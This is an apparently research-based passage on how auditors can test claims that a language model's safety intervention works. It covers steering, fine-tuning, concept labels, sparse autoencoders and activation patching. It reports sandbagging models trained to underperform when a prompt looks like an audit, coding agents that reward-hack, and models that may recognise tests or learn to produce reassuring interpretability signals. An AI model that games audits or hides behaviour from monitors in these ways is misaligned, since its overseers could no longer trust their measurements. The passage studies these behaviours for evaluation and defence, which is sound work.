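Both forms of fine-tuning showed the same trade-off as steering. They expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt did, but lost more relevance. With prompts in languages other than English, the loss of relevance grew for 11 of the 13 methods that Yang and colleagues compared, while the concept was usually expressed about as strongly. An auditor who tests only in English could easily miss the larger loss.

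These studies mostly measure how well a method adds a concept, but a safety intervention usually has to remove one, so their rankings may not hold for suppression. A user may also be able to get a model to ignore a written instruction, which is a reason to want something stronger than a prompt. Still, if putting "Do not help with weapons" in the system prompt works as well as suppressing the concept and causes no more wrong refusals, the developer needs another argument for suppression, such as resistance to attack.

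### The Acceptance Cards audit

Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Acceptance Cards*, propose a standard for claims about safe fine-tuning that combines several of these tests. Their main experiments use the smaller Gemma 2 model and a training recipe that makes it "sandbag", which means doing worse on purpose when a prompt looks like part of an audit. They then modify the recipe in ways that are supposed to reduce the problem. The quantity they try to shrink is

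gap = accuracy in ordinary use − accuracy under audit

A claim has to pass four checks:

- **Reliability.** The model answers 48 questions in 20 wordings each. The auditor resamples whole questions 5,000 times, and the 95% interval for the change in the gap must lie entirely below zero.
- **Fresh subjects.** On 300 questions about subjects absent from the training data, the gap must shrink by more than two standard errors.
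- **Mechanism.** The change in the weights must fit the type of mechanism that the developer claims. The auditor measures how far the change extends along a direction for the unwanted behaviour, and divides this by how far it extends along a direction for the ordinary task. A ratio below 0.6 suggests that the training targeted the behaviour. A higher one suggests that it weakened everything together.
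- **Transfer.** The same recipe must achieve a comparable reduction on another task, such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

Konrad and colleagues applied this to 46 cells, each a combination of recipe, settings, task and model. None passed all four checks, but six of the cells are baselines and only one cell had results for every check. That cell, a published defence called SafeLoRA, failed all four, or three on a more generous reading of its claimed mechanism. The reliability check had results for only 14 cells (15 elsewhere in the paper). Three of them passed, and all three then failed on fresh subjects. For most of the rest, the evidence is missing, which Konrad and colleagues distinguish from failure.

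The closest case was a recipe called AC-AdamW, which reduced the gap by 15.6 points on the original questions (interval 4.6 to 27.3). On the 300 fresh questions it reduced the gap by 5.2 points, short of the required 7.4. Two repeat training runs gave reductions of 5.4 and 4.7 points, so there may well be a small real effect, but all three runs were tested on the same fresh questions. The recipe passed the mechanism check because the claim was only of a general weakening and the ratio was 0.939. Transfer was undefined because the baseline model had zero accuracy under audit on the sycophancy task.

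The recipe also reduced accuracy on the original questions in ordinary use from 52.9% to 41.0%, a loss of 11.9 points. The gap is the difference between accuracy in ordinary use and accuracy under audit, so its fall of 15.6 points means that accuracy under audit rose by only 3.7. About three-quarters of the improvement came from lower accuracy in ordinary use. Konrad and colleagues require developers to report this loss, but a recipe can pass their standard however large the loss is. An auditor should add a limit on lost accuracy, because otherwise a developer could close the gap completely by making the model equally bad in both settings.

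The checks for reliability, fresh subjects and transfer would work just as well for a concept-level intervention, but the mechanism check wouldn't, because it uses the change in the weights.

### Models that recognise a test

The sandbagging model shows how badly a test can mislead, which is a problem for every test described so far. Before the AC-AdamW recipe, the model had a 31-point gap between two settings that used the same fresh questions and differed only in framing. Konrad and colleagues produced this gap deliberately, so it doesn't show how common such behaviour is in commercial models.

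Using more test prompts doesn't solve this. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 2% of requests that look like tests and 20% of those that don't. An auditor who sends 10,000 obvious test prompts will get a 95% confidence interval of about 1.7% to 2.3%, even though the rate for requests that don't look like tests is ten times higher. Comparing the model before and after the intervention may not help either. Fine-tuning a model to refuse prompts that resemble well-known tests could teach it to recognise the tests, and the measured improvement would then be much larger than the one users get. A concept-level intervention can fail similarly if the rule that triggers it responds to blunt test prompts but misses the vaguer requests of real users.

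The most direct check, used by Konrad and colleagues, is to ask each question twice, once phrased like an audit and once as an ordinary request. A large difference between the answers casts doubt on all the other results. Finding no difference is only mildly reassuring, since the model may be responding to cues the auditor didn't think to vary. Real customer requests, with personal details removed, are better test material than prompts from a public benchmark.

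### Automated auditors

Writing realistic tests by hand takes time, so researchers have started using AI models to write them. In Petri, a widely used tool, an auditor model invents a scenario and simulates the user and the software environment. The model under test responds, and a judge model scores the transcript from 1 to 10 for the behaviour of interest.

Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, found that the score for the same tested model can depend heavily on the background material the auditor model receives. They audited coding agents for "reward hacking", in which an agent gets around an impossible task by cheating, and ran about 20 audits for each combination of models and material. The average score fell when the auditor had a real codebase to draw on, from 4.8 to 1.3 for one pair of auditor and tested model and from 3.9 to 1.8 for another. Scores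 rose for all four pairs when the auditor had records of how the tested model had behaved on a related benchmark, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1.

The records may not have mattered much, because giving the auditor only the benchmark's abstract produced most of the increase. The abstract probably told it which kinds of situation lead to cheating. The reason the codebase lowered the scores is less clear. The lower scores could be closer to normal behaviour, since those two pairs also produced more realistic scenarios with the codebase, or the codebase may have limited the auditor's freedom to set traps. The judges saw few signs that the models knew they were being tested, but a model can react to a test without saying so.

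Slater and colleagues found no consistent effect for sycophancy or for compliance with harmful instructions, so the sensitivity may be specific to some behaviours. Their first judge, Claude Sonnet 5, refused so often that they replaced it with a panel of three other models. Their auditor, GPT-5.6 Sol, triggered safety blocks in only some conditions.

A Petri score is therefore not an estimate of how often a model misbehaves in use. It can still support a comparison if the auditor model, its instructions, its background material and the judge are the same before and after the intervention. A developer who gave the auditor benchmark records as background for the first test and a codebase for the second could show a large improvement without having changed the model.

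## Checking that a concept means what its label says

Suppose a developer says that harmful answers fell because they suppressed a weapons concept in the model. An auditor has to check that the direction labeled "weapons" represents weapons before asking whether suppressing it caused the fall. A direction is a list of numbers, and its label has no effect on how it works. This check doesn't apply to fine-tuning, which doesn't involve labeling any part of the model.

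### Where labels come from

To make a probe or a difference-of-means direction, people usually sort texts into two groups and name the direction after the first group. That label can be wrong if the groups also differ in some other way. For example, if all the weapons texts were news reports and all the others were recipes, the direction might separate news from recipes.

A sparse autoencoder learns its entries first, and an AI model usually names them afterwards. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) followed a typical procedure in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, up to 15 of the passages that activated an entry most strongly, and it wrote a short description such as "math expressions". They then gave a second copy of the model the description and 100 passages, half of which activated the entry, and asked it to identify which ones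 did. The entry's label score is the share of passages it classified correctly.

Guide Labs named Steerling-8B's labelled concepts before training the model. It had a language model write tags for 44 million short passages, which produced about 14 million distinct tags. Guide Labs then sorted the tags into 80,000 clusters, dropped the incoherent ones, had a language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. According to its technical report, a separate annotator model learned to assign these concepts to any passage, and the annotator's output became the training labels for Steerling-8B. A concept called "weapons" would therefore initially mean whatever the annotator treated as weapons.

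### Testing a label on new text

Suppose 1% of the texts on a service concern weapons, and the weapons concept activates on 90% of those texts and 2% of the others. Out of 10,000 texts, it activates on 90 of the 100 that concern weapons and 198 of the 9,900 that don't. Only 90 of its 288 activations, or about 31%, are correct.

A test with equal numbers of weapons texts and harmless texts would hide this. With 100 of each, the same detector would fire on 90 weapons texts and 2 harmless ones, so 98% of its firings would be correct. On the real service, harmless texts are 99 times as common as weapons texts, so if the developer's filter acts whenever the concept fires, more than two-thirds of its actions would fall on harmless texts.

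The label scores for sparse autoencoders come from tests split evenly between texts that activate the entry and texts that don't. Suppose a description scores 90%, with errors spread evenly over the two halves, and the entry activates on 1% of ordinary texts. Of the ordinary texts that the AI marks as matching the description, only about 8% would activate the entry.

An auditor can measure the share of correct firings by running the concept over a random sample of real traffic and having people read a few hundred of the texts on which it fired. These should include weak firings as well as the strongest, because the label usually came from the strongest. Random sampling is a slow way to find misses. In the example, only 10 of the 9,712 texts that didn't activate the concept concern weapons, so it is easier to collect weapons texts from elsewhere and count how many activate it.

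The auditor should also write near misses, such as a question about a nail gun or a chess player's favourite weapon against the Sicilian Defence. The reverse case, where someone may ask for help with "the device" without using a word for a weapon, matters more for safety. A concept that mainly responds to vocabulary would not respond to that request. A plain list of weapon words is a good baseline. If the list does as well as the concept on all of these texts, the developer has little reason to say that the concept captures meaning.

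Testing the concept on translations of the same texts shows whether the label holds in other languages. If the concept detects 90% of weapons texts in English but 40% in Hindi, the label "weapons" is accurate only for English. Guide Labs found one concept in Steerling-8B that covers "you" in six languages, so the model's concepts can span languages, though a common pronoun is probably an easy case.

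Another test is for the auditor to turn the concept up and read what the model writes. If the label is "references to Paris", the output should mention Paris more often. Bhalla and colleagues turned this into a standard measure called the intervention success rate. Sparse autoencoders did worse on it than the logit lens, a simpler method that reads an activation as scores for words in the vocabulary and so doesn't need invented labels. Bhalla and colleagues think that a high error rate in labelling sparse autoencoder entries is part of the reason. The test is useful but not conclusive, since experiments that change activations can also produce misleading results.

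### Neurons whose meaning seems to change with the dataset

What a concept seems to mean can depend on the texts used to test it. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a neuron (a single number in an activation) in BERT, an early language model from Google, can appear to encode one simple concept when it encodes something far more complex. The pattern it seems to follow can change with the dataset. The same illusion arises for linear combinations of neurons, which include concept directions.

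"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" attributes the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences. Even if a direction responds to a complicated mixture of things, the sentences in one dataset that activate it most strongly may have something simple in common. A developer using a collection of news articles could therefore mislabel a direction "weapons" in good faith, and an auditor who tested it on more news articles would wrongly confirm the label.

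Some researchers think careful design avoids the problem. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) focuses on neurons that help predict one particular next word, which should behave more consistently than neurons in general. It draws examples from The Pile, a large mixture of text collections, and each neuron's top examples come from at least two of these collections. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum only in certain contexts. An auditor can take a similar precaution by testing a concept separately on forum posts, fiction, manuals and customer chats, and rejecting a label that fits only some of them.

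### Comparing the label with a randomised model

An explanation of a trained model should change if someone destroys what the model has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tests whether this holds for saliency maps, which are images meant to show which parts of a picture mattered to a classifier. Adebayo and colleagues replaced a classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backward, and recomputed the maps after each step.

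The maps from two of the methods, Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM, barely changed, even though the network could no longer recognise anything. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without any training. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test. In a second test, the researchers trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, and the Guided Backprop maps still highlighted plausible parts of the image. Someone judging the maps by eye would have accepted explanations that had little to do with what the classifier had learned.

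Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the choice of pictures may have caused some of the failures. If a picture contains a single object in the middle, the correct map for a trained network highlights that object, but the map for a random network may also highlight it. They built pictures with two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, where only one determined the right answer. Guided Backprop then gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks. They accept that an explanation has to depend on the model, but they worry that the test may be too easy to pass, so passing it is only weak evidence for a method.

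In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check on sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of those models with random weights. They then had a language model describe 100 entries from each autoencoder and scored the descriptions. In many settings, the random models' entries scored about as well as the trained models'.

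A random model can do this because even random weights turn the same word into similar activations each time. An entry that fires on the word "gun" can therefore exist in an untrained model, and the label "gun" would be accurate. Heap and colleagues did find more abstract entries in the trained models, where entries in later layers responded to a wider range of words. Entries in the random models responded to only one or a few. The gap in scores was also larger for small models, which fits earlier work on one-layer models. Because random models can have accurately labeled entries for single words, auditors have another reason to use texts about weapons that contain no weapons vocabulary.

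### Sparse autoencoders with nearly random directions

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the model. In their closest comparison, they gave each entry a random direction and let training turn it by no more than about 37 degrees. The model they used, Gemma-2-2B, has activations with 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions are almost at right angles, so every entry stayed fairly close to its random start. These restricted autoencoders had an average label score of 0.87, against 0.90 for normal ones. Their scores were also close for detecting a given concept with a single entry (0.69 against 0.72) and for editing facts, such as moving Paris to Japan without changing the language people speak there (0.73 against 0.72).

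This result is weaker than it may seem, because the directions could still move a little and training could choose which texts activated each entry. The scores for editing facts fell to between 0.57 and 0.62 when the directions were completely fixed. When the triggers were random and fixed instead, only about 30% of entries had label scores above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not of the method itself.

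This result also doesn't show that the labels were wrong. A score of 0.87 means that the descriptions predicted fairly well when the entries fired, at least in an evenly split test. But the result does undermine the further step from "this entry fires on weapons texts" to "this is the model's own concept of weapons". With 73,728 entries, some will match almost any topic by chance. That is acceptable for a developer who needs only a detector, but not for one who claims to have removed the concept the model uses.

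In a separate experiment, Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, so they could check which features each autoencoder found. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, three of the four types of autoencoder found only 7–9% of the features, almost all among the most common. The fourth type, TopK, found 43%. All four reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, so good reconstruction did not show that an autoencoder had found the right features. Dangerous topics are rare in ordinary text, and nerve agents are rarer than weapons in general, so the concepts that matter most for safety may be among the hardest to find.

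### Whether another training run finds the same concept

Training an autoencoder starts from random numbers determined by a setting called the seed. If "weapons" is a real unit inside the model, it should still appear when the seed changes. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in the seed. In one with 131,000 entries, trained on part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the entries also appeared under other seeds. They conclude that the entries are a useful way to divide up the model's activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

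Defenders of the method reply that better design makes the results more consistent. *Position* reports a consistency of 0.80 between runs for TopK autoencoders, but this is an average correlation between matched entries, so it isn't directly comparable with the 30% share. Paulo and Belrose had found TopK less stable than an older type, which suggests that training details matter a good deal.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) partly reconcile these findings in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. For each entry, they estimated the chance that a similar one would reappear in another run. The stable entries carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict text. The unstable ones mattered little individually, and most were rare and responded to surface features of the text. But different runs found the same small region of the activation space and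 divided it into different directions, so the unstable entries weren't just noise.

An auditor can ask the developer to retrain the autoencoder with, say, five seeds and look for the weapons entry each time. If it appears in all five, the label refers to something reproducible. If it appears only once, the developer may have labeled an artifact of that run, or one arbitrary direction in a group of directions that together represent weapons. In the second case, the auditor should test the whole group, because suppressing one direction could leave much of the concept in place.

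### When a labelled slot carries something else

Concept layers such as Steerling-8B's avoid the problem of naming directions afterwards, at least for the labelled concepts, but they have a weakness called leakage, where a concept's score carries information that its label doesn't cover. Guide Labs gives the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender.

Leakage can occur even when the detector is accurate. Suppose the weapons slot scores 0.9 on weapons texts about men and 0.7 on weapons texts about women. If any score above 0.5 counts as a detection, the slot classifies all of these texts correctly. But the model's output depends on the score itself. If the slot's direction has a dot product of 1 with the weights for "his", the slot adds 0.9 to the logit of "his" in the texts about men and 0.7 in the texts about women. Setting the score to zero would then change how the model uses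 pronouns as well as how it talks about weapons.

Training encourages leakage because the model also has to predict text, and extra information in a concept's slot can help it do so. Guide Labs tries to limit this by replacing the model's own concept scores with the annotator's labels during training. The labels are only yes or no, so they can't carry extra information. The company always does this at first, then less often as training continues, so the model relies more on its own scores and leakage becomes possible again. Guide Labs also penalizes overlap between the labelled and unlabelled concepts, but the penalty acts only on the unlabelled side, so it doesn't stop a labelled slot from taking on a second meaning.

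To test for leakage, an auditor can hold the labelled topic constant and vary something else. For example, they might swap "he" and "she" in 500 texts about weapons and compare each text's scores before and after. A consistent gap would show that the slot responds to gender as well as weapons. The same method works for language, politeness or the apparent nationality of the writer, but the auditor will find only the leaks they think to look for.

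### What Steerling-8B's exact arithmetic settles

A GreaterWrong post about Guide Labs' release of Steerling-8B notes that the company trained the model's concept activations to match labels. The post argues that this could make the model look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. It compares this to "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the same signals that people use to inspect it. A model trained this way might learn to produce reassuring signals while making its decisions through other computations.

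Guide Labs has a good reply to the part about causal effect, because an auditor can calculate exactly how much each concept adds to each logit, such as the 2 that the weapons concept added to "detonator" in the earlier example. The auditor can therefore identify a concept that looks active but contributes almost nothing.

But the calculation doesn't use the label. If someone shuffled all 33,732 names so that the weapons slot became "gardening", the slot would still add exactly 2 to "detonator". The reply therefore shows how much a slot contributes but not what it represents. Guide Labs also distinguishes between causal and semantic faithfulness, and classifies leakage as a failure of semantic faithfulness.

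Guide Labs has some separate evidence for its labels. For 100 concepts, it listed the words that were unusually common in the passages the annotator had assigned to each, and asked nine people to name the theme. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and judged the word list incoherent in 17%. In a second round, eight people rated how well different labels fitted the word lists for 34 concepts, without knowing where the labels came from. The company's labels averaged 3.98 out of 5, labels written by other people 3.50, and labels borrowed from similar concepts 2.72 or less. This is decent evidence that the labels suit the annotator's categories. But the word lists came from the annotated passages, not from Steerling-8B's activations, so the study doesn't show that the model's slots follow those categories.

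The annotator's labels are also rather loose. An AI judge rated their relevance on new passages at an average of 2.94 out of 5, where 2 meant that the concept was at least minimally present. Guide Labs recorded only which concepts the annotator found in a passage and did not check that the others were absent. The labels therefore can't be used to measure how often a slot fires when its concept is absent, which determined the result in the base-rate example.

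Two other measurements concern the model itself. One compares Steerling-8B's concept scores with the annotator's labels on new passages and gives a loss of about 0.002. A loss this small proves little, because almost every concept is absent from almost every passage. The annotator assigned only about eight concepts to a passage in its own test, so a detector that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability, 8 in 33,732, would have an average loss of about 0.0023. This comparison is rough, since the number of concepts per passage may differ between the two tests.

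For the other measurement, an AI judge rated how well the tokens most promoted by each concept's direction matched the concept's label. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5 over a random sample of concepts. This measurement is more informative because training never directly required a direction to promote words that fit its label. However, an individual concept, such as weapons, could score far better or worse than the average.

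The base model's weights are public, so an outsider can test that slot directly. They would run the model on a random sample of ordinary texts, and on separate sets of weapons texts and similar texts that aren't about weapons. People who can't see the slot's scores would decide which texts concern weapons.

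## Checking that the effect comes through the named concept

A direction can be correctly labelled and still play no part in the behaviour it supposedly controls. A model may represent at one layer that a request concerns weapons but compute its answer from other information. Suppressing the weapons direction could then reduce harmful answers for an unrelated reason, for instance because it disrupts later layers. After confirming the label, an auditor therefore still has to find out whether the effect comes through the concept. The weight-based check in *Acceptance Cards* can't show this.

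### Copying a state from one run into another

The main tool is activation patching, which copies all or part of a model's internal state from one input's run into another's. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate it with landmarks:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activation at one chosen place.
2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but replace the activation at that place with the saved one.
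3. Check whether the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome".

If it does, the chosen place carries landmark information that the rest of the model uses. Copying a state is a fairer test than adding a vector the experimenter chose, because the model produced the copied state in response to a real input.

For the concept of weapons, an auditor could pair "To build a bomb, you need a" with "To build a bench, you need a". They would copy the model's internal state from the bench run into the bomb run and measure how far the logit of "detonator" falls relative to that of "plank".

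The auditor can also copy only the part of the state that lies along one direction d:

patched h = h + (p′ − p)d

Here p is the amount of the direction in the current run and p′ the amount in the other run. With the activation (2, 1) and the direction (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier examples, p is 2. If p′ is 0.5 in the bench run, the patched activation is (2, 1) − 1.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.1, −0.2). Its amount along d is 0.5, and the part at right angles to d is unchanged.

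This patch could make "plank" more likely for several reasons even if the model doesn't keep its information about weapons in that direction.

### Pushing harder than the model ever does

Pushing a model's activations along a direction can change its answer even if the model never uses that direction to choose one. In the same way, cutting the power stops a lift, but lifts don't normally stop at a floor that way. *AxBench* and other steering benchmarks measure how well a push works, not whether the model uses the direction when nothing is pushing it.

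Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, found examples of both kinds. They trained language models with 7 billion weights to work through a list of moves and write down the state of a small system after each one. They then altered the internal representation of one written state while leaving the text unchanged. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the altered state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When the researchers changed the next move, the result changed accordingly. This is strong evidence that the model was computing from the edited value.

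Ordinary steering gave different results in two settings. One model had to change verbs from present to past tense, and another had to translate English into Spanish. The steering vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as large, respectively, as the typical natural change in the activation. At natural size they had very little effect. Copying the natural activation at the steered layer alone produced less than 2% of the gain from copying it at that layer and every later one. Shih and colleagues chose these two settings because steering worked well in them, so the results don't show how common the problem is.

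The steering direction may not matter much. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) reports that random directions, or a single neuron in each block of the model, can steer effectively if the strength adapts to the context, though they rarely did with ordinary linear steering. A developer whose system adjusts the strength for each prompt therefore needs a control that adjusts it in the same way.

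### A pathway that is normally dormant

The problem remains even when the push is kept to a natural size. Makelov and colleagues showed that patching along a direction can switch on a pathway that the model never uses on its own. This can happen when the patched direction combines a disconnected direction with a dormant one. The value along a disconnected direction differs between the two inputs but doesn't affect the output. The value along a dormant direction is the same for both inputs, but changing it would change the output. Patching along a direction halfway between them can change the answer, even though patching along either one alone can't.

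In their toy example, a network turns an input x into three internal numbers, (x, 0, x), and multiplies them by the output weights (0, 2, 1), so the output equals x. The first number is disconnected because its weight is 0. The second is dormant because it is always 0, although its weight is 2. The third carries the input to the output.

Running the network on 1 gives the state (1, 0, 1), and running it on 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Suppose we patch the second run into the first along the halfway direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2. The two states differ by 4/√2 along it, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0) to the first state and produces (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, the same as if the input had been 5. The patch picks up the difference between the inputs from the disconnected number, but it changes the output through the dormant number, which is 0 for every real input.

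Makelov and colleagues then found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. The model had to complete sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and stop after words like "John gave a bottle of milk to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier research had found that some components pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and later components use that to pick the other name. One layer's MLP, which sits between them, contributes very little. It expands the activation to 3,072 numbers and then compresses the result to 768, so at least three-quarters of the 3,072 dimensions are disconnected from the MLP's output.

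The researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction until patching along it changes the answer as intended. They measured how much of the model's preference for the right name disappeared, where 100% means that the model no longer preferred either name on average.

| What they patched | In the MLP | In the main state passed between layers |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
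| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole state | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, one direction apparently removed nearly half of the preference, but copying everything, including that direction, made the model slightly more confident in the right name. In the main state, the three results were broadly similar. The direction there was also close to the one that later components read, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, where 1 means identical. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the main-state direction is faithful to the model's computation and that the MLP direction is an interpretability illusion.

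They also found illusory directions after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so finding such a direction is weak evidence of what the MLP learned. They expect to find one in any unused MLP that sits between two components that communicate, which would make the illusion common.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) comes from the group that developed DAS. They agree that such cases will be common but reject the word "illusion". In their view, these cases are facts about how networks represent information, and a good method should find them.

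Their main technical objection is to the test in the middle row of the table, which removes a direction's disconnected part. Both sides agree that (0, 0, 1) is the good direction in the toy network. But Wu and colleagues calculate that it keeps only 20% of its effect without its disconnected part, so the test would reject it.

They are right that the test fails in the toy network. The same arithmetic leaves the illusory direction with 40%, twice as much as the good one. If the shortened directions are rescaled to length 1, as in an ordinary patch, both keep their full effect. The network has only one output, so removing the disconnected part always leaves the same direction, and the test can't distinguish the two. Makelov and colleagues had already noted that the toy example's labels are artificial and depend on the choice of axes. In GPT-2, however, the test did separate the two directions,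 and the −8% for the whole MLP doesn't depend on the test.

Wu and colleagues also point out that patching the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of the answers, which they interpret as a failure to find any structure. They add that a percentage fall in preference can mislead. If the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference halves but the answer stays the same. That example doesn't fit this experiment well, because GPT-2 started with average odds of about 33 to 1 in favour of the right name. A 46.7% fall in preference lowers those odds to about 6.5 to 1, which is a real change even if it rarely flips the answer.

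Their criticism of a second experiment, about facts, is more convincing. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and tested it on the same pair, so the direction may only force one particular answer. For the sentences about names, they had tested with new names and templates.

The remaining dispute is mostly about how to describe the MLP. It might play no part in the task, or it might contain two signals that normally cancel out, in which case the patch changed one without the other. Makelov and colleagues consider cancellation less likely, since it would have to occur in very many places. An auditor doesn't have to settle this, because on either view the MLP as a whole doesn't normally push the answer in the direction that the patch did. A developer therefore couldn't cite the patch as evidence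 that it does.

### Why a part can have more effect than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain when patching part of a state can have a larger effect than patching all of it. They proved that if a state is split into parts at right angles to each other, the effects of patching each part add up, to first order, to the effect of patching the whole state. This approximation assumes that the later layers respond roughly linearly to the change. Under that assumption, one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if patching the rest moves the output in the opposite direction.

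Suppose a state has two numbers, the output weights are (3, −1), and switching from the first input to the second changes the state by (1, 1). Copying the whole state from the second input's run into the first's changes the output by 3 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 2. Copying only the first number changes it by 3, and copying only the second changes it by −1. Copying the first number produces 150% of the whole effect, but this doesn't make that number a purer representation of the concept, because switching the input itself changes both numbers and changes the output by 2.

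A trained direction can go further. The largest effect that any single direction can have here is

½ × (2 + √10 × √2) ≈ 3.24

where √10 and √2 are the lengths of the weights and the change. This direction lies midway between the two, at about (0.97, 0.23). Patching along it moves the first number by 1.17, although the input moves it by only 1. The direction at right angles has an effect of −1.24, so the two still add up to 2.

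The dormant pathway is the special case where the whole effect is zero. With weights (0, 1) and a change of (1, 0), copying everything has no effect, but the two diagonal directions have effects of ½ and −½, which cancel. In Steerling-8B's concept layer, the shares of a logit add up exactly, so an auditor can see directly whether other concepts were offsetting the one the developer names.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested how much of this excess comes from the way researchers train directions, using 90 tasks and 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion weights. At the last state before the output, copying the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input. DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, a fine-tuning loss that keeps rewarding a higher probability for the wanted answer. Its directions had a median effect 1.64 to 3.00 times that of replacing the whole input, depending on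 the model. When they started from the same directions but trained them to match the effect of replacing the whole input, the result was typically within 3.0% of it, so the excess came largely from the training objective.

The researchers compared trained directions with whole-state patching at 18,221 places inside six small models. The trained direction had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. In one example, a model judged a movie review containing the word "cherished". Copying the whole state at that word moved the answer by 9% of the total effect, while patching along the trained direction moved it by 86%. Most of the extra effect disappeared when the researchers held fixed the model's attention, which is how much each position draws on the others. Patching along the trained direction had apparently made the model attend to that word more than it did with either input.

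At 4,300 places, patching the trained direction had a significant positive effect but patching the whole state did not. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the total. This mismatch can distort rankings of methods. On CausalGym, a benchmark that scores methods for locating concepts by the size of the effect they produce, DAS scores a median of two to three times as high as whole-state patching.

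### A three-step reporting check

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting three things next to the effect of any trained direction:

1. The effect of copying the whole state at the same place, with a confidence interval. The copy can include one other part of the sentence if that makes the effect larger.
2. The direction's effect divided by the whole-state effect. If the ratio is clearly above 1, the excess belongs to the training objective and is not stronger evidence about the model.
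3. Whether the whole state has any clear effect. If it has none and the direction does, the result is not evidence that the model uses that place.

They also advise repeating the test with attention held fixed. The whole check takes at most five runs of the model for each pair of inputs, so the compute required is not a good reason to omit it.

The third step applies to the MLP direction in GPT-2 because the whole MLP pushed the answer slightly the wrong way. The direction in the main state has a ratio of 140.7/123.6, or about 1.14, even though Makelov and colleagues had good independent evidence for it. A ratio above 1 therefore doesn't show that a direction is wrong, because the check measures the size of an effect, not whether the direction represents the concept.

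How a developer found the direction matters too. Under simplified conditions, a difference-of-means direction has the same first-order effect as the whole state, because it wasn't trained to have a larger one. Tanyel and Ayvaz warn that an edit trained to remove a behaviour may suppress it through a route the model doesn't normally use and leave the normal route in place. They haven't tested this. Their experiments copied states between inputs in base models, so their figures don't apply to suppression in a commercial assistant.

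### Where a fact is and where an edit works

Developers sometimes conclude that a concept must be at a certain layer because an edit there worked. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the link between where a fact is stored and where editing works, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, had learned.

They located facts using causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added random noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "The Space Needle", which cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They then restored the clean activations at a few neighbouring layers and measured how much of the probability this recovered. Separately, they edited the weights at different layers to make the model give a false answer, and checked whether the tracing results predicted the layers where editing would work.

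The tracing result did not predict how well an edit would succeed. At the editing method's default layer, the correlation between the two was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

Part of the reason may be that average editing success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact, which is closer to what a safety intervention does. In these tests the choice of layer explained much less, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. They conclude that locating a fact and finding the best place to edit it are different questions, and that success at one may not be evidence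 about the other. Makelov and colleagues offer a mechanism in which an edit to one layer's weights can also work by activating a dormant pathway.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a similar problem with truthfulness, which is more like the behaviours that safety interventions target. An earlier method had selected 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Steering the chosen heads with that method's simple vectors worked far better than steering random ones, which looked like good evidence that truthfulness was located there. Wang and Veitch then trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, and random sets often did just as well as the chosen one. Of 24 single heads picked at random, 5 matched the result of fine-tuning across the whole model.

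The first comparison was misleading because the simple vectors suited the chosen heads better than the random ones. If a developer trained its own direction but generated the control directions at random, an auditor should ask for controls with the same amount of training.

### Controls to ask for

These experiments suggest five controls for a developer's claim that it suppressed a concept. The figures in the table are invented for the weapons example and show the kind of result to look for. An effect of 2.0 means "detonator" loses 2.0 logits relative to "plank".

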